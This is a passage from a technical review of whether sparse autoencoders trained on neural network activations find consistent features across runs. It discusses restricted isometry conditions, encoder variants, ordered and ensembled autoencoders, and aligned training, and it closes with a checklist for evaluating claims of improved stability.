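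It is unclear whether the problem affected the original result. Fel and colleagues report standardising the data, which would have removed the average, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or the accompanying software library. They conclude that the reported scores lack the correction, which goes a little too far because a short public example need not match the code behind the full experiments. In any case, the shared start is a more serious problem than the offset. An offset of 0.298 would have raised a similarity from 0.90 to 0.93, so it could explain only a small part of the score.

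### The same dictionary with different codes

An analyst can match atoms to check whether two runs found the same directions, but not whether the corresponding features are active on the same inputs. Nelson and colleagues prove that two autoencoders can have identical dictionaries and reconstruct the data equally well, yet use different features.

Take four atoms in a plane: (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). There are two ways to write the point (1.4, 1.4) with two atoms:

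1.4 · (1, 0) + 1.4 · (0, 1)

1 · (0.8, 0.6) + 1 · (0.6, 0.8)

Both are exact, and they share no active features. One encoder could always use the first pair and another the second. Every comparison of atoms would then show perfect agreement, but an analyst who looked up which features respond to this input would get a different answer from each encoder.

The restricted isometry condition excludes such cases. It requires that combining a small number of atoms gives a vector of roughly the same length as the code:

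(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

The atoms are again the columns of D. A small δ means that the atoms in the combination are nearly perpendicular. For two atoms, δ is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between them. In the example, the difference between the two codes is (1.4, 1.4, −1, −1). Its squared length is 5.92, but the corresponding combination of atoms is zero, so the condition fails for every δ below 1. When the condition holds with δ below 1, two different codes cannot give the same activation.

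Checking every possible set of atoms would take far too long. Nelson and colleagues therefore check only sets that occur in the data, each made up of the atoms active on either of two data points, and call the resulting condition the approximate restricted isometry property. They prove that two autoencoders nearly agree on atoms and codes, up to order and sign, if both satisfy this condition, both have a small reconstruction error on practically all data, and the data contain varied enough combinations of atoms. The disagreement shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. While verifying the proof in the proof-checking language Lean, they found that one of their assumptions about the variety of the data was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one.

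They also use the condition as a training penalty. The penalty sums each atom's squared cosines with the others in a set, then averages these sums over the set. A set of 80 random directions in 768 dimensions would score about 79/768, or 0.10. An ordinary TopK autoencoder on Pythia-160M scored 0.18, and the penalty reduced this to 0.11 in an autoencoder that also allowed negative codes. The active atoms in that autoencoder were almost as close to perpendicular as random directions.

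### Better reconstruction with less agreement

Nelson and colleagues made three changes to a TopK autoencoder. First, they kept the 40 code entries with the largest absolute values instead of the 40 largest, so entries could be negative and one atom could represent two opposite directions. Then they added the penalty. Finally, they replaced the usual encoder with one that refines the code in five steps.

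They tested each version on artificial data made from 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions, and on activations of Pythia-160M. The table shows the reconstruction error, the average similarity of matched atoms, and roughly how many of the 40 active features two runs share on an input, converted from the paper's overlap score.

| Version | Artificial: error | Artificial: atom similarity | Artificial: shared features | Pythia: error | Pythia: atom similarity | Pythia: shared features |
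|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.61 | 8 | 0.166 | 0.81 | 23 |
| Negative codes allowed | 0.318 | 0.94 | 26 | 0.177 | 0.87 | 31 |
| With penalty | 0.318 | 0.93 | 26 | 0.179 | 0.86 | 28 |
| With penalty and five-step encoder | 0.001 | 1.00 | 40 | 0.148 | 0.80 | 22 |

The first row for the artificial data is not a fair test of TopK, because about half of the true weights were negative and TopK cannot represent them with a single atom. In the more informative second row, two runs had nearly the same atoms but shared only 26 of 40 active features. When Nelson and colleagues used orthogonal matching pursuit, a search algorithm that picks atoms one at a time, with the same dictionaries, about 38 of the 40 agreed. The dictionaries were good enough, but the simple encoder could not find the right codes. The five-step encoder solved this problem almost completely.

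On both Pythia and DINOv2, the five-step encoder again had the lowest error, but its runs agreed least on both the atoms and the active features. Nelson and colleagues suspect that different runs end in different optima. Better reconstruction can come with lower stability, and a success on artificial data may not carry over to a real network.

The penalty also had mixed effects, reducing the number of shared active features by about three on Pythia and raising it by about two on DINOv2. Allowing negative codes, the simplest change, gave the best agreement on Pythia, though with a slightly higher error than TopK.

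Greater agreement did not make the features more useful on standard tests. In one test, researchers remove a misleading cue, such as gender in a classifier for professions, by setting features to zero. Ordinary TopK scored highest, at 0.38, and the other versions scored 0.29 to 0.35. Nelson and colleagues note that this test may favour TopK, because zero clearly means "absent" only when codes cannot be negative.

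### Ordering, combining and aligning features

Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, try to remove the arbitrary order of features. They train an autoencoder to reconstruct the data as well as possible from the first feature alone, from the first two, and so on. In a linear autoencoder, similar training gives the principal components in order of variance instead of an arbitrary rotation of them.

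On artificial data with 100 atoms in 80 dimensions, runs of the ordinary autoencoder were more similar to each other (0.57) than to the true atoms (0.48), which suggests that they shared some of the same errors. Ordering raised the similarity between runs to 0.66 and the similarity to the true atoms to 0.81.

The gain was smaller on a language model, Gemma-2-2B. With 4,096 features, the ordered autoencoders' early features were more stable than those of Matryoshka autoencoders, an earlier design that orders groups of features instead of single ones. Over the whole dictionary, the ordered autoencoders were less stable than the Matryoshka ones.

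Wang and colleagues also trained ordered autoencoders on two different text collections, starting from the same seed. The similarity was about 0.8, and the order of the features was almost identical. Wang and colleagues suggest that part of this agreement came from the shared seed, because the late features had hardly moved from their starting values. They support this explanation by comparing the trained autoencoders with their starting points.

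Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, combine several runs instead of making single runs agree. One version averages the reconstructions of autoencoders with different random starts. This is equivalent to a single autoencoder that contains all their atoms, including those found in only one run. Another trains each autoencoder on what the previous ones failed to reconstruct. Gadgil and colleagues report better reconstruction and higher stability than for a single autoencoder with the same total number of features.

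Their stability measure uses each feature's best match in other runs, which favours ensembles. In the nine runs of Paulo and Belrose, 42% of features had a match in a given other run, but about 65% had a match in at least one of the other eight. An ensemble of eight could therefore look more stable than a single run even if the features themselves were unchanged. Comparing the ensemble with one large autoencoder does not rule this out, because larger dictionaries tend to share fewer features across runs.

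In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) propose an alternative to archetypal autoencoders. They require each feature's encoder direction w and decoder direction d to satisfy w · d = 1. If an activation is exactly zd, the encoder then computes w · (zd) = z, the correct strength, before adding its offset. In existing autoencoders, w · d had a correlation of 0.65 with how well a feature matched one in a second, larger autoencoder.

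In ReLU autoencoders with about 4,000 features, the constraint reduced the share of features that never activate from about 20% to almost none. On Gemma-2-2B, with about 65,000 features, atoms from different seeds were closer to each other throughout training than in ordinary autoencoders. Comparing seeds throughout training is a better test than comparing them only at the end, but Brzozowski and Chung show the improvement as a curve and do not state its size.

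Fewer inactive features could also explain some of it, and may explain part of the gap between TopK and L1 training in Song and colleagues' results. The features that were already active may not have become any more stable.

### A checklist for claims of improved stability

1. List everything that differed between runs: the starting atoms, the starting encoder, the order of the data and the data themselves. Count a clustering or any other result that all runs reused as fixed.
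2. Measure the similarity before training. It should be close to the chance level for that number of features and dimensions.
3. Plot the similarity during training, and check how far each feature moved from its own starting point.
4. Give the ordinary method the same start as the new one. If it then agrees just as well, the new constraint is not the cause.
5. Subtract the average activation before computing cosines, and use the same matching rule and number of features for every method.
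6. Score inactive features separately, and compare methods at similar sparsity and reconstruction error.
7. Check whether matched features are active on the same inputs, as well as whether their atoms are similar.
8. Repeat the comparison on new data, and on artificial data with known atoms. If the runs become more similar to each other but not to the true atoms, they are agreeing on the wrong answer.
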